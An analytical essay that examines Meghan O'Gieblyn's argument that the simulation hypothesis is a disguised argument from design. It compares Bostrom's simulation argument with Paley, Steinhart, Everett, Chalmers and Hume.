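# Meghan O'Gieblyn on the simulation hypothesis as a disguised theological argument

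## Bostrom's simulation argument and its religious analogies

Meghan O'Gieblyn is an American essayist who studied at Moody Bible Institute, an evangelical college in Chicago, and later lost her faith. In a 2017 essay and her 2021 book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, she argues that the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a computer simulation, restates an old argument for a creator in technical language.

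Most current talk of the hypothesis goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. But Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, did not argue that we live in a simulation. He argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level of development survives to reach a "posthuman" stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in simulating its own ancestors.
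3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

That three-way conclusion is the simulation argument, and the simulation hypothesis is only its third option, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Whether the theological reading fits depends a good deal on which one the reader means.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that conscious experience does not require a carbon-based brain and that a computer running a suitable program would have it too. He takes this as given but concedes that it is "not entirely uncontroversial," and anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can reject the argument at this step. He needs only a fairly weak version of the assumption, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, say synapse by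 synapse, would produce experience. He does not claim that any machine that behaves like a human being is conscious.

Bostrom next estimates the computing power of a posthuman civilization, by which he means one that has most of the technology we can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on matter and energy. Such a civilization may take hundreds of thousands of years to arrive, but the argument works equally well on any timescale. Bostrom cites a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and puts a human brain at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Multiplying the brain figure by 100 billion people and 50 years of life each, he gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the whole mental history of humankind. (His factors actually come to about ten times that, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.) He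 calls a simulation of that history an ancestor-simulation. On these numbers, a single planet-sized computer could run one in a tiny fraction of a second.

Simulating the surroundings adds little to the computing power required, because the beings who run the simulation need not compute every atom. They can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look through a microscope. If a simulated person notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

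The third step is a count. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor-simulation then contains about H people as well, so H cancels out and leaves this formula:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, and f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage. Of the civilizations that reach it, f_I is the fraction that want to run ancestor-simulations, or that have at least some members with both the wish and the means. N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs. The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilization's original, unsimulated history.

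Some invented values show how the formula behaves:

| f_P | f_I | N_I | f_sim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | about 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | one in a billion | 1,000,000 | about 0.0001 |
| one in a billion | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | about 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

In the first row, one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a million. That makes ten thousand simulated histories for every original one, so nearly everybody lives in a simulation. In the second row, posthuman civilizations are hardly ever interested, and only about one person in ten thousand is simulated. The third row gives the same result because hardly any civilizations become posthuman.

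The formula doesn't determine f_P or f_I, which describe civilizations that nobody has observed. Bostrom does have grounds for estimating N_I, and a million is a low estimate. The planet-sized computer could run that many simulations in about fifteen seconds, even at the highest estimate of the computation each brain requires. With N_I so large, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is minuscule. Even the halfway case in the last row requires the product of the two fractions to be one in a million, and a larger N_I would require a smaller product. The arithmetic therefore leaves three possibilities, and concluding that the third is true requires further evidence about the first two.

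Cancelling H hid a mistake that Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out eight years later in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The civilizations that go on to run simulations might have had far fewer people beforehand than the ones that never do. Their simulations would copy only those small populations, so most people could live outside simulations even if all three propositions were false. Either of two repairs preserves the three options. One assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, though the argument still holds if they differ by a factor of a million. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before the posthuman stage, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail, which means 20 billion people at a time for some 100 million years. The other repair counts only people at a particular point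 in history, such as those born around the time of the first one-megahertz processor.

### From a fraction to a belief

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to move from the fraction of observers who are simulated to how confident you should be that you are one of them. He writes it as Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x. If you knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you had no information about whether your own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, your confidence that you live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. If 30% of the population carries it and you have never had your genome sequenced, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, however different you are from everyone else in other ways. He also argues that if everyone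 knows that almost all people are in simulations, and everyone bets on being in one, almost everyone wins.

The principle covers only the question of which observer you are. It does not require dividing belief evenly among rival theories when evidence is lacking. Bostrom does advise spreading one's credence "roughly evenly" between the three options, but that advice rests on a judgement about how little we know, not on the principle.

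Bostrom says the first option might hold because some powerful technology, such as self-replicating nanobots, usually destroys the species that invents it. It would also hold if civilizations collapsed, or stayed near our level for a very long time and then died out. For the second to hold, posthuman civilizations would have to converge so closely that virtually none had even a few rich individuals who wanted to run ancestor-simulations and were free to do so. Perhaps they would all ban the simulations because of the suffering inside them, and be able to enforce the ban, or perhaps they would lose the desire to run them.

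One consequence is that unless we are in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run one. In the earlier draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) directed this point at a "transhumanist dogma." Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, including death. Bostrom argued that they could not both expect a posthuman future full of ancestor-simulations and assume that they were living in the original world. The published version makes the same point without the word "dogma."

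Bostrom has remained far from certain that the hypothesis is true. In a 2009 reply to a critic, in *The Simulation Argument*, he wrote that he did not argue that we should believe we are in a simulation, and that he believed we probably are not. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. He also remarks that people who hear the argument often find it obvious which option is true, but disagree about which one.

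### Gods, demigods and an afterlife

Bostrom himself noted the likeness to religion. He writes in the introduction to the 2003 paper that the argument suggests "naturalistic analogies to certain traditional religious conceptions," and he returns to these analogies near the end, after completing the argument, when he considers what would follow if the third option were true.

Bostrom writes that posthumans running a simulation are in some ways like gods to the people inside it. They created the world those people see and have superior intelligence. They are "omnipotent" in that they can interfere even in ways that break the simulated world's physical laws, and "omniscient" in that they can monitor everything that happens. Bostrom puts both words in quotation marks, and they mean less here than they do in theology. Both powers come from the paper's engineering section, where the simulators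 keep track of what every brain believes and can rewrite it.

A simulated civilization might itself become posthuman and run simulations on computers inside its simulated universe, as one virtual machine can run inside another. Our simulators might then be simulated too, and so might theirs. Bostrom calls the simulators in this hierarchy demigods, and all except those at the fundamental level of reality are "subject to sanctions by the ..." The machines at the fundamental level have to do all the computing, so if simulating a posthuman civilization takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulators to shut us down just before we become posthuman.

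Bostrom suggests that further thought along these lines could end in a "naturalistic theogony." A theogony is an account of the origin and descent of the gods; a naturalistic one would study the levels of simulation and what they imply for their inhabitants. If nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level, the only one that is not simulated, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. An afterlife "would be a real possibility." Even the civilization at the bottom cannot know that it is unsimulated, so it too has a reason to behave well, which strengthens everyone else's reason to do so. Bostrom also offers a possible answer to the problem of evil, the question of why a good creator would permit suffering. Perhaps nobody suffers, and the simulators have given us false memories of pain. He calls this farfetched and adds that nobody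 can take it seriously while in pain.

The likeness between the simulation argument and religion is beyond dispute, since Bostrom drew it himself. Most of the passage was already in the 2001 draft, with the afterlife in a footnote. But no step of the argument depends on the analogies, and the formula and the three options would stand without them. Bostrom also calls the analogies "loose" and maintains that the simulators would be natural beings under natural laws of their own. He doesn't draw any religious practice from the analogies, and he writes that our best guide to how such creators have set up our world is the ordinary empirical study of it.

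### Paley's watch

Simulators can resemble gods without the simulation argument resembling an argument for God's existence. The classic argument to compare it with is the argument from design, which infers an intelligent maker from order or apparent purpose in the world. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the best-known statement of it in 1802.

In *Natural Theology*, Paley imagines striking his foot against a stone while crossing a heath. If someone asked how the stone came to be there, he might answer that it had lain there forever. That answer would not work for a watch. A watch has a coiled spring, a chain that carries the spring's motion to a series of wheels, brass parts that won't rust as steel would, and a glass cover that keeps the hands visible. The parts fit together for a purpose, and the watch would not tell the time if they were shaped or arranged differently. Paley concludes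 that the watch must have had a maker who understood its construction and designed its use.

Paley then applies the inference to nature, where he finds the same signs of contrivance in greater number and complexity. His first example is the eye, which he compares to a telescope. Light entering an eye from water needs a more curved surface to focus it than light entering from air, and the lens of a fish's eye is much rounder than that of a land animal. Paley thinks an instrument-maker could hardly have shown a better grasp of the principle.

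Paley answers several objections in advance. He argues that we can infer a designer even if we have never seen anyone make a watch, and even if this one sometimes goes wrong. The inference also holds if the watch can produce other watches, since we would still have to account for the mechanism that does it. An endless series of watches leaves the design unexplained, just as an infinitely long chain can't hold itself up any more than a short one can. Paley wants to explain the fitting of means to ends, and he separates this from the question of how the first watch came to exist. That second question is closer to the cosmological argument, which infers an ultimate cause or reason from the fact that anything exists.

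He also allows that the maker might be "an agent of a different species," or have a different nature from ours. At this stage of the book he has argued only for an artificer, not yet for the God of Christianity, and a sufficiently capable programmer would qualify as an artificer.

### Popular versions

Many people have encountered the simulation hypothesis without Bostrom's other two options. The most famous case is an answer that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, gave at Recode's Code Conference in California on June 1, 2016 (The Washington Times, 2016), which Snopes (2017) transcribes at length. Musk said that forty years earlier there was Pong, with two rectangles and a dot, and that now millions of people play together in photorealistic 3D. He argued that with "any rate of improvement at all," even one a thousand times slower than today's, games 10,000 years from now will be indistinguishable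 from reality. Because billions of devices will run these games, he put the chance that we are in base reality, the level that is not itself simulated, at "one in billions."

Musk went on to say that we should perhaps hope that we are in a simulation, because otherwise something may have put an end to civilization. Either we create simulations indistinguishable from reality or civilization ceases to exist, he said, and "Those are the two options." He thus includes Bostrom's first option, extinction, though it has no effect on the odds he quotes. He leaves out the second, which in terms of the formula means that he sets f_I close to 1 without comment. His argument also does not address consciousness. The player of a video game is outside the game, and better graphics do not show that the characters could have experiences. Bostrom's argument needs simulated people who are conscious, and he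 states that as an assumption.

Others shorten the argument in the same way. LessWrong's *Simulation argument*, an entry on a discussion site where people read Bostrom closely, calls it an argument "for the simulation hypothesis" and describes it as reasonable to assume that civilizations with enough computing power would certainly use it to run simulations. In *Blurred Lines in “God, Human, Animal, Machine”* (2021), a review of O'Gieblyn's book for the Chicago Review of Books, Ed Simon writes that Bostrom argues we actually are, in effect, in a video game.

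The popular versions also tend to give the simulators motives. *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* reports that Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the makers of a simulation would want it to be more interesting than base reality, as the makers of films and games do. The astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, whom Snopes also quotes, argues from intelligence alone rather than from Bostrom's count of minds. If some being is as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, he finds it easy to imagine that our lives are "just the creation of some other entity for their entertainment." In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says much less about what the simulators want. He doubts that we can understand the ways of posthumans, and suggests that they might regard recreation as an inefficient way of getting pleasure.

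## O'Gieblyn's case that the simulators are a designer God

O'Gieblyn first made the comparison in "Ghost in the Cloud: Transhumanism's Simulation Theology," an essay in the spring 2017 issue of the magazine *n+1*, according to The Kurzweil Library's *God in the Machine*. The Guardian ran an abridged version, which the Oxford Martin School reproduces on its website. The essay is mostly about transhumanism and Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, and Peterson (2017), in *Transhumanism*, recommends it for that reason. O'Gieblyn discusses Bostrom in only a few paragraphs, written as memoir.

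In 2006, a few years after O'Gieblyn left Bible school, a bartender lent her Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicts that people will transfer their minds to computers and live forever. By December she was spending her afternoons at the public library, and a series of links led her to Bostrom's paper. Most of it struck her as "esoteric calculations," but its discussion of the afterlife gripped her. According to her essay, Bostrom noted that if we are software, we might be "resurrected" in another simulation after death, or the programmers might "promote" us to base reality. She grants that none of this requires anything supernatural, but writes that it was "essentially an argument for intelligent design," the name American creationists use for the claim that nature shows the work of an intelligent cause.

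Her only support there is Bostrom's remark that the simulators are in some ways like gods, which leaves open how anyone reasons to their existence. She also reports the paper as concluding that we "likely" live in a simulation, which is only the third of Bostrom's options. Her claim about design was therefore an assertion in 2017, and she gave most of her reasons for it four years later.

Bostrom's paper contains neither of the two quoted words. It says an afterlife is possible but doesn't describe one. A plausible source for them is Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University whom O'Gieblyn quotes elsewhere in the essay. Steinhart (2010), in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, worked out how Bostrom's afterlife might happen. The computer running our universe records each life, and the simulators use the record to re-create the dead person, either in another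 simulation or with an artificial body in their own civilization. Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, calls the move to the simulators' level "promotion" and credits the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Bostrom, citing the 2003 paper. A reader of Steinhart could easily think the word was Bostrom's, but O'Gieblyn gives no source for it, so this is a guess. In any case, she doesn't misrepresent Bostrom's view by much, because his 2025 FAQ mentions the same two destinations, a different simulation and a different level of reality.

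### The virtuous engineers

On an online forum she then found a link to a collection of "simulation theology," articles by admirers of Bostrom's theory. Their authors were software engineers, programmers and "the occasional philosopher." One piece of reasoning, the "Argument for Virtuous Engineers," went roughly like this:

1. Our creators have very sophisticated technology.
2. Building such technology takes "long-term stability" and "rational purposefulness."
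3. Nobody can cultivate these qualities without social harmony.
4. Only virtuous beings can achieve social harmony.
5. So it is reasonable to assume that our creators are benevolent.

O'Gieblyn doesn't say in her essay who made this argument. The closest match in print is an argument that Steinhart, in his 2014 book *Your Digital Afterlives*, attributes to people who accept the simulation hypothesis. It holds that engineers able to create a universe like ours must be highly rational, and that rational beings recognize their moral obligations and the value of other rational beings. The engineers therefore know that they ought to promote the people who evolve in their universe, and they will do it. This argument infers virtue from rationality and has no step about social harmony. An article on Patheos, a religion website, does have such a step. It argues that advanced design work takes a great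 deal of cooperation, so the designers are probably more virtuous than we are. But it mentions David Chalmers's book on simulation, which came out in 2022. If O'Gieblyn's chronology is right, both texts are too late to be what she read, and the source of the argument remains unidentified.

The argument is weak where it moves from step 4 to step 5. The builders could live in harmony with one another and still mistreat the beings they simulate, just as humans who cooperate well with one another also run factory farms. In his 2012 paper, Steinhart considers a similar objection, that the simulators may care as little about simulating us as we care about simulating insects. He replies that a rational being chooses the best, and that if it simulates other rational beings, it will want their lives to continue in the best way. Discussing a related argument for a benevolent computer, he concludes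 that the computer's goodness "is probably as defensible as the goodness of God."

For O'Gieblyn that is a discouraging standard. Her own doubts had begun at Bible school, when she read *The Brothers Karamazov* and could not see how a benevolent, omnipotent God would allow so much suffering. Part of the appeal of Kurzweil's future was that it had no such God. Human beings would bring about their own redemption, and nobody could blame them if the path was messy. The simulation hypothesis puts a creator back in charge of the world, and its enthusiasts promptly had to argue that the creator was good. This is the essay's best evidence for her reading, because these writers were doing theology without having set out to. But it is evidence only about what people do once they accept the hypothesis, and Bostrom's reasoning for it could still be quite unlike a theologian's.

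### Christ as an avatar

O'Gieblyn was soon inventing her own simulation theology. She speculated that God might be the designer and Christ his digital avatar, who had entered the simulation to advise us on surviving as a species. Or the world might be a contest in which each programmer invented a religion, sent in a prophet and scored points for converts. She searched the prophetic books of her old study Bible for signs of the "cybernetic revolution" and began to wonder whether she could pray to beings outside the simulation.

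These ideas were less eccentric than they must have felt. In *Digital Theology*, Steinhart lists the incarnation among the Christian doctrines that the simulation hypothesis might explain, since whoever runs the computer could send a representative into our universe. He quotes Moravec's suggestion that people running a simulation could download their minds into a body inside it and upload themselves again afterward. On prayer, the Patheos article argues that it is rational to thank the simulators and even to talk to them, but pointless to ask for favors, because they designed the laws of nature and probably won't break them. Bostrom's simulators, by contrast, could break those laws.

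According to Steinhart, digital theologians regard Christian doctrines as mythological interpretations of the fact that we live in a simulation. O'Gieblyn came close to this view when she suspected that transhumanist ideas might *be* the events the Bible describes. Her later thesis is the reverse, that the simulation hypothesis is religion in technical vocabulary. The resemblance between Christian doctrine and the simulation hypothesis fits both views equally well. To choose between them, she needs evidence about where the ideas came from or an analysis of the reasoning behind them.

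The essay also supplies evidence from O'Gieblyn's own life. She writes that transhumanism attracted her because it was grounded in science, but that she ended up consumed by the "referential mania and blind longing" that she thinks animates all religious belief. She has kept her distance from the subject since. After interviewing a Florida pastor who calls himself a Christian transhumanist, she concludes that she had disavowed Christianity and then spent ten years trying to re-create its visions. Her experience is good evidence of the hold the idea can have on someone who has lost a religion, but much weaker evidence about the idea itself, because a person raised on prophecy may find it in many places. Bostrom had written in his 2001 draft that the hypothesis, properly understood, should not tend to make us "go crazy."

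### The argument in chapter 8

O'Gieblyn returned to the simulation hypothesis in chapter 8 of *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, in the part called "Paradox," and this time she addressed the reasoning behind it. MindBlog's *Are we living in a simulated world?* (2023) reprints extracts. She introduces the hypothesis as this century's favorite variation on Descartes's skeptical thought experiment, in which our minds deceive us about the world. Bostrom rejects that comparison in his FAQ. A skeptic begins with doubt and asks for a reason to give it up, whereas Bostrom begins by assuming that the world is much as we take it to be and offers empirical reasons to revise that picture. His correction doesn't weaken her main thesis, because design arguments also begin with the observed world and end with a positive claim about it.

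Her thesis is that "for all its supposed 'naturalism,'" the simulation hypothesis "is ultimately an argument from design." A hypothesis is a claim, not an argument, so she presumably means the reasoning that leads people to accept it. She places it in a long lineage of creationist rhetoric that uses human technologies to argue that the universe must have had a conscious designer. The obvious ancestor is Paley, who compared the world to a watch and inferred a watchmaker. On this reading, people in each age take their most impressive machine, observe that such machines never arise without an engineer, find that the world resembles the machine, and conclude that the world had an engineer too, which for people with computers means a programmer.

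Some links in this lineage are real. Steinhart finds early forms of many ideas of digital theology in Charles Babbage, the English inventor of mechanical computers, whose *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* of 1837 was a work of natural theology. Others besides O'Gieblyn have also taken Bostrom's argument for an argument about a creator. The philosopher David Pearce called it perhaps "the first interesting argument for the existence of a Creator in 2000 years," in a remark that Bostrom put on his website. Bostrom also tells of a lifelong atheist who called it the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard and became an agnostic on the spot.

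Steinhart considers Pearce's remark an overreaction, but he builds a design argument on Bostrom's foundations. He argues that our universe has complex internal structure, that anything with such structure had an intelligent designer, and that the designer of our universe is a civilization at a deeper level rather than God. That civilization had a more intelligent designer, and so on without end. God is only the limit of this series, an infinitely powerful mind that nobody designed. Steinhart had to add the premise about complex structure himself, and in his 2012 paper he counts modified design arguments and Bostrom's argument as separate reasons to believe we live in a simulation. If they are separate, O'Gieblyn's "ultimately" needs more defense than the lineage provides.

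### Information and mathematical order

O'Gieblyn also thinks the hypothesis could answer a common objection to the view, proposed by some physicists, that the universe fundamentally consists of information. The objection is that information has to be stored in something, as a file is stored on a disk. She attributes this point to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, although the physicist Rolf Landauer is better known for it. If the universe were a program, the information would be stored in hardware in the programmers' universe, where we could never detect it. We would notice only the higher-level structure of the software, its patterns and laws.

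In the extracts on MindBlog, she says the hypothesis would help by explaining why nature has discernible mathematical regularities and by rooting them in something more solid than abstractions. She suggests that Galileo was perhaps "not so far off" when he imagined the universe as a book God had written in the language of mathematics, though under the hypothesis the programmers would have written it in binary code.

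This is the most attractive part of her case, because it uses the simulators to explain something, much as creationists used God. But it suits a different simulation from Bostrom's. The simulators would need a vast machine to compute our whole universe. Steinhart cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed about 10^120 operations so far. Bostrom's ancestor-simulation, which fakes the surroundings, needs at most about 10^36. Bostrom thinks it unlikely that we live in a fully detailed simulation, even if such simulations are possible, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones. In a simplified simulation, the laws that physicists discover need not be the program's own rules. The simulators might only be making it look as if those laws hold, perhaps by imitating the physics of their own world, and then the order of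 that world would need explaining.

The hardware raises a similar difficulty. The programmers' disk is a physical object in their universe. If that universe also consists of information, it needs a disk somewhere else. If it doesn't consist of information, matter can exist without being information, and we lose much of the reason for thinking that our own universe is made of it. Steinhart stops the series by making God "pure hardware," which is not software running on anything deeper.

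### Where base reality came from

Chapter 8 also contains the objection that the simulation hypothesis, followed to its conclusion, explains nothing about the universe or its origins. Presumably there would still be a base reality where the first posthumans built the first simulation. Those posthumans would have descended from us or from some other species that had evolved on a planet, so the question of where the universe came from is "only pushed back one degree." MindBlog prints the passage with an opening quotation mark but no closing one, so the words may be O'Gieblyn's narration or those of someone speaking in the chapter.

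The speaker assumes that the levels can't go on forever. Bostrom was less sure, calling the metaphysical status of that claim "somewhat obscure." Even an endless series wouldn't help much. Leibniz imagined a geometry book that had always been copied from an earlier copy. Each copy can be explained by the one before it, but that doesn't explain why such books exist at all. Steinhart substitutes computers for the books and, like Leibniz, looks for the answer outside the series. In his later book, he abandons the regress because each earlier designer has to be greater than the one it explains, which leaves more to explain at every step. He starts instead with the least impressive god possible and has the gods improve from there.

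Critics of creationism have long made the same complaint, that a maker who explains the world needs explaining too. Theists reply that God exists necessarily, or contains the reason for his own existence, but nobody can say that of programmers who evolved on a planet. A design argument like Paley's can still succeed without explaining where the designer came from, so the objection counts most heavily against anyone who wants the simulation hypothesis to explain why anything exists at all, as the cosmological argument tries to do.

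O'Gieblyn's thesis contains three independent claims. One is that the simulators resemble God. Bostrom grants a loose resemblance, but Steinhart, following Hume, points out that a designed world is evidence only for designers of finite perfection. He classes people who believe in simulators as atheists. Bostrom says the simulation hypothesis neither implies nor rules out an all-powerful and perfectly good deity, who might have created the simulators along with everything else.

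O'Gieblyn also claims that the reasoning resembles a design argument. This is the most ambitious of her three claims, and it depends on whether Bostrom infers the simulators from the order of our world or from something else. Her remaining claim, that the explanation fails where creationism fails, doesn't depend on how he infers them, since base reality would go unexplained whatever convinced us that we live in a simulation. This failure also counts against the simulators' likeness to God, because theologians invoke God to end questions about origins, while the same questions would arise about programmers who evolved.

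## Whether the simulation argument is an argument from design

Whether Bostrom infers the simulators from the order of our world depends on what he treats as evidence. As far as their texts show, none of the philosophers discussed here was answering O'Gieblyn. Steinhart wrote seven years before her essay appeared, and Bostrom's 2025 FAQ discusses religion without mentioning her.

### What Bostrom counts as evidence

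Paley sees signs of contrivance in a watch that he doesn't see in a stone on a heath, and he argues that an eye has them too. Bostrom's argument depends on there being no such difference between simulated and original worlds. In the 2003 paper, he applies his indifference principle on the condition that we have no information from which to predict how the experiences of simulated minds would differ from those of original ones. If simulated worlds looked designed and original worlds didn't, we could find out which kind we live in by looking around, without counting minds. Finding Paley's marks of design would therefore give us a different argument for simulators and make Bostrom's redundant.

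Bostrom applies the same reasoning to planets in his FAQ. Suppose that advanced civilizations can make lifeless planets habitable and seed them with life. Then either almost no civilizations at our stage ever acquire this ability, or almost all that acquire it choose not to use it, or we almost certainly live on a seeded planet. He doesn't endorse this "terraformation argument," because an exact parallel would require several doubtful assumptions, including that civilizations can't directly detect whether their planet was terraformed. But it has the same form as the simulation argument, and none of its premises concern how well the Earth suits its inhabitants.

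The evidence that Bostrom thinks would change the odds is also unlike Paley's. We should think it less likely that we live in a simulation if we discovered that some hazard destroys practically every advanced civilization, and more likely if our own civilization came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight. Paley's evidence, such as the structure of the eye, has no bearing on either possibility. Bostrom is also unconvinced by reports of glitches in the simulation, since hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would explain them better.

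In the extract on MindBlog, O'Gieblyn describes the creationist lineage as arguing that the universe "could not have come about" without a designer. Bostrom's reasoning assumes nearly the opposite, since his count includes histories that no one simulated, in which people like us evolved and eventually learned to build simulations. A theist may add that God made the universe where this happened, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think so.

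The philosopher Ted Everett (2010), in *An Argument for Humean Creationism*, also reasons by counting, though he readily calls his conclusion creationism. He asks us to imagine looking after 99 brains in vats, each of which receives exactly our experiences and so believes it is the attendant. At most one of these hundred streams of experience comes from the real room, so we should be at least 99% confident of being a brain in a vat. Everett then delays the signal to the brains by ten minutes. He argues that this makes no difference, because you can't tell whether you are the attendant now or one of the brains ten minutes from now. He thinks we are related in the same way to simulated people of the future. If m worlds with experiences like ours ever exist, including the real one, the probability that ours is artificial is (m − 1)/m.

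Everett brings in a design argument only after the count has persuaded him that we have a creator, and he uses it to judge what sort of creator we have. He expects computers to generate most artificial worlds automatically, and most of those worlds to be horrible failures. Ours is orderly and pleasant by comparison, which may be a reason to infer a deliberate and attentive creator.

A defender of O'Gieblyn could reply that all these writers still extrapolate from human artifacts to the cosmos. Paley had watches and telescopes, Bostrom has computers, and Everett mentions video games and the online world Second Life. This is the best point in favor of her lineage, but Paley and Bostrom use artifacts differently. Paley says that the eye is like a telescope and infers a similar cause, so a critic can attack the comparison. Bostrom extrapolates from existing machines, as any technology forecast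 does, to predict that computers will be able to produce experiences like ours. He doesn't argue that the universe resembles a computer program, so a critic has to show that the engineering won't work, that the machines wouldn't be conscious, or that hardly anyone would run them.

Other arguments for simulators do reason from design. Steinhart calls a universe finely tuned for something if its basic features make that thing common and slight changes to them would make it rare. He doubts that our universe is tuned for life, because we have little evidence that life is common, but he thinks it is tuned for the evolution of complexity. He argues that the best explanation is that an intelligence that values complexity designed it, and concludes that we live in a simulation made for that reason. David Chalmers, the philosopher who wrote *Reality+*, also thinks that design arguments can support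 a simulator as well as they support God, according to Information Insights' *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*. These arguments fit O'Gieblyn's description exactly, but they don't fit Bostrom's ancestor-simulations very well, because people who re-create their own past would presumably copy the physics they already had, and that physics would be as finely tuned as ours.

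Popular discussion of the simulation hypothesis is more mixed. Jamin Hübner, a professor of Christian studies, writes in Christianity Today's *Friend, Have You Heard the Good News About the Simulation Hypothesis?* (2017) that the hypothesis closely resembles the appeal to design and fine-tuning, and asks how listening to Elon Musk differs from listening to an advocate of intelligent design. One clear difference is that Musk, in his 2016 remarks, reasoned from the progress of video games. On a later podcast, however, he expressed a view that Paley could have shared, saying that God or the simulator, "the supreme being, or beings, reveal themselves through physics" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Deus ex Machina, Part 1*). O'Gieblyn's thesis is therefore true of some popular arguments for the simulation hypothesis, but it misdescribes the argument that made the hypothesis respectable.

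### How much Bostrom concludes

In her 2017 essay, O'Gieblyn writes that Bostrom concluded we "likely" live in a simulation, but she omits his condition. In the introduction to his paper, Bostrom says that if the vast majority of minds like ours belonged to simulated people, we would be rational to think that we are "likely among the simulated minds." If we divide our confidence roughly evenly between his three options, as he advises, the simulation hypothesis gets about a third, which is less than an even chance.

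Chalmers reaches a similar figure but lists more ways to avoid the conclusion. In his *Précis of Reality+*, he argues that we probably live in a simulation unless there is a "sim blocker," something that prevents simulated beings like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. Bostrom's first two options are sim blockers. So are the possibilities that no simulated being could be intelligent or conscious, that simulators would avoid creating conscious beings, and that the simulations would take too much computing power. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he puts the chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible at 50% or more, and the chance that many will exist if they are possible at 50% or more. He treats these as roughly independent and multiplies them to get a combined chance of at least 25%.

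Paley concluded that the watch must have had a maker. Neither Bostrom nor Chalmers makes so strong a claim about our world, but Everett goes beyond listing options and calls his creationism "almost a certainty." He gets there by dismissing the alternatives. He expects any ban on creating simulated worlds to fail, much as attempts to control the internet have, because a single dissident with a powerful enough computer could make innumerable worlds in a basement. This dismissal is too quick, because Bostrom's second option also covers civilizations in which nobody wants to run such simulations, and one dissident today is poor evidence about what posthumans will want.

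An argument can also support the existence of a creator without proving it. Someone who gave a creator no chance of existing and then accepts Bostrom's reasoning has to give it some chance. The atheist in Bostrom's FAQ who became agnostic may have responded sensibly to an argument with three possible conclusions, except that he mistook the simulators for God. The error in O'Gieblyn's essay matters less to her book, where she writes about the hypothesis and names Musk and Neil deGrasse Tyson among its proponents.

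### Lesser creators

In his FAQ, Bostrom stresses that the simulators would fall far short of God. They would be natural beings, perhaps finite ones, with limited knowledge and power, and might themselves be subject to a supernatural God. He sees no direct logical connection between the hypothesis and the God of the theistic traditions.

This objection to O'Gieblyn is weaker than it looks, because design arguments have never established the traditional God on their own. David Hume made the point in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, before Paley wrote. Everett quotes two passages. In one, Hume imagines admiring a ship and then discovering that its carpenter was "a stupid mechanic" copying an art that others had improved over many ages by trial and error. Many worlds might likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one. In the other, Hume asks why several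 deities should not have combined to make a world, as many people combine to build a house or a city. A team of fallible programmers who learned on earlier versions is very close to what he had in mind. Patheos similarly compares the engineers to the gods of ancient Greece and Rome.

Everett takes Hume's suggestion literally. The creators he imagines may be ordinary people in their own world, but toward ours they are all-powerful, all-knowing and effectively eternal. He once wrote a small program that ran a thousand people through a thousand years of history, a thousand times over, in about five minutes. If the people in such a program were conscious, their creator would see whole ages of their history pass within hours. He also matches simulators' possible motives to existing theologies. People who made worlds for fun and meddled in them would resemble the Greek gods, people who made them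 out of kindness would resemble the Christian God, and experimenters would leave their subjects in the universe of deism, whose creator does not intervene. He expects machines to make most worlds with no one watching, so he thinks the most common case would be "a kind of super deism."

Chalmers compares the simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who made this world but isn't in charge of all of reality. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had always considered himself an atheist but could at least take this version of God seriously. The simulator need not be good or wise, and made only a little of what exists, possibly very little. *Reality+* suggests that simulators interested mainly in our lives might create only the Earth, and *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* adds that everything beyond the Solar System could be patterns of light that only look like stars and galaxies.

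Chalmers also refuses to call any simulator a god. In a passage from *Reality+* that Information Insights quotes, he writes that a god must be worthy of worship and that a simulator would not be, even one that was all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. But he adds that no possible being is worthy of worship, and that he wouldn't feel bound to worship the God of Abraham either. His standard therefore excludes God along with the simulators and doesn't distinguish between them. Information Insights, writing from a Christian point of view, complains that he gives no argument for the standard beyond his own intuition.

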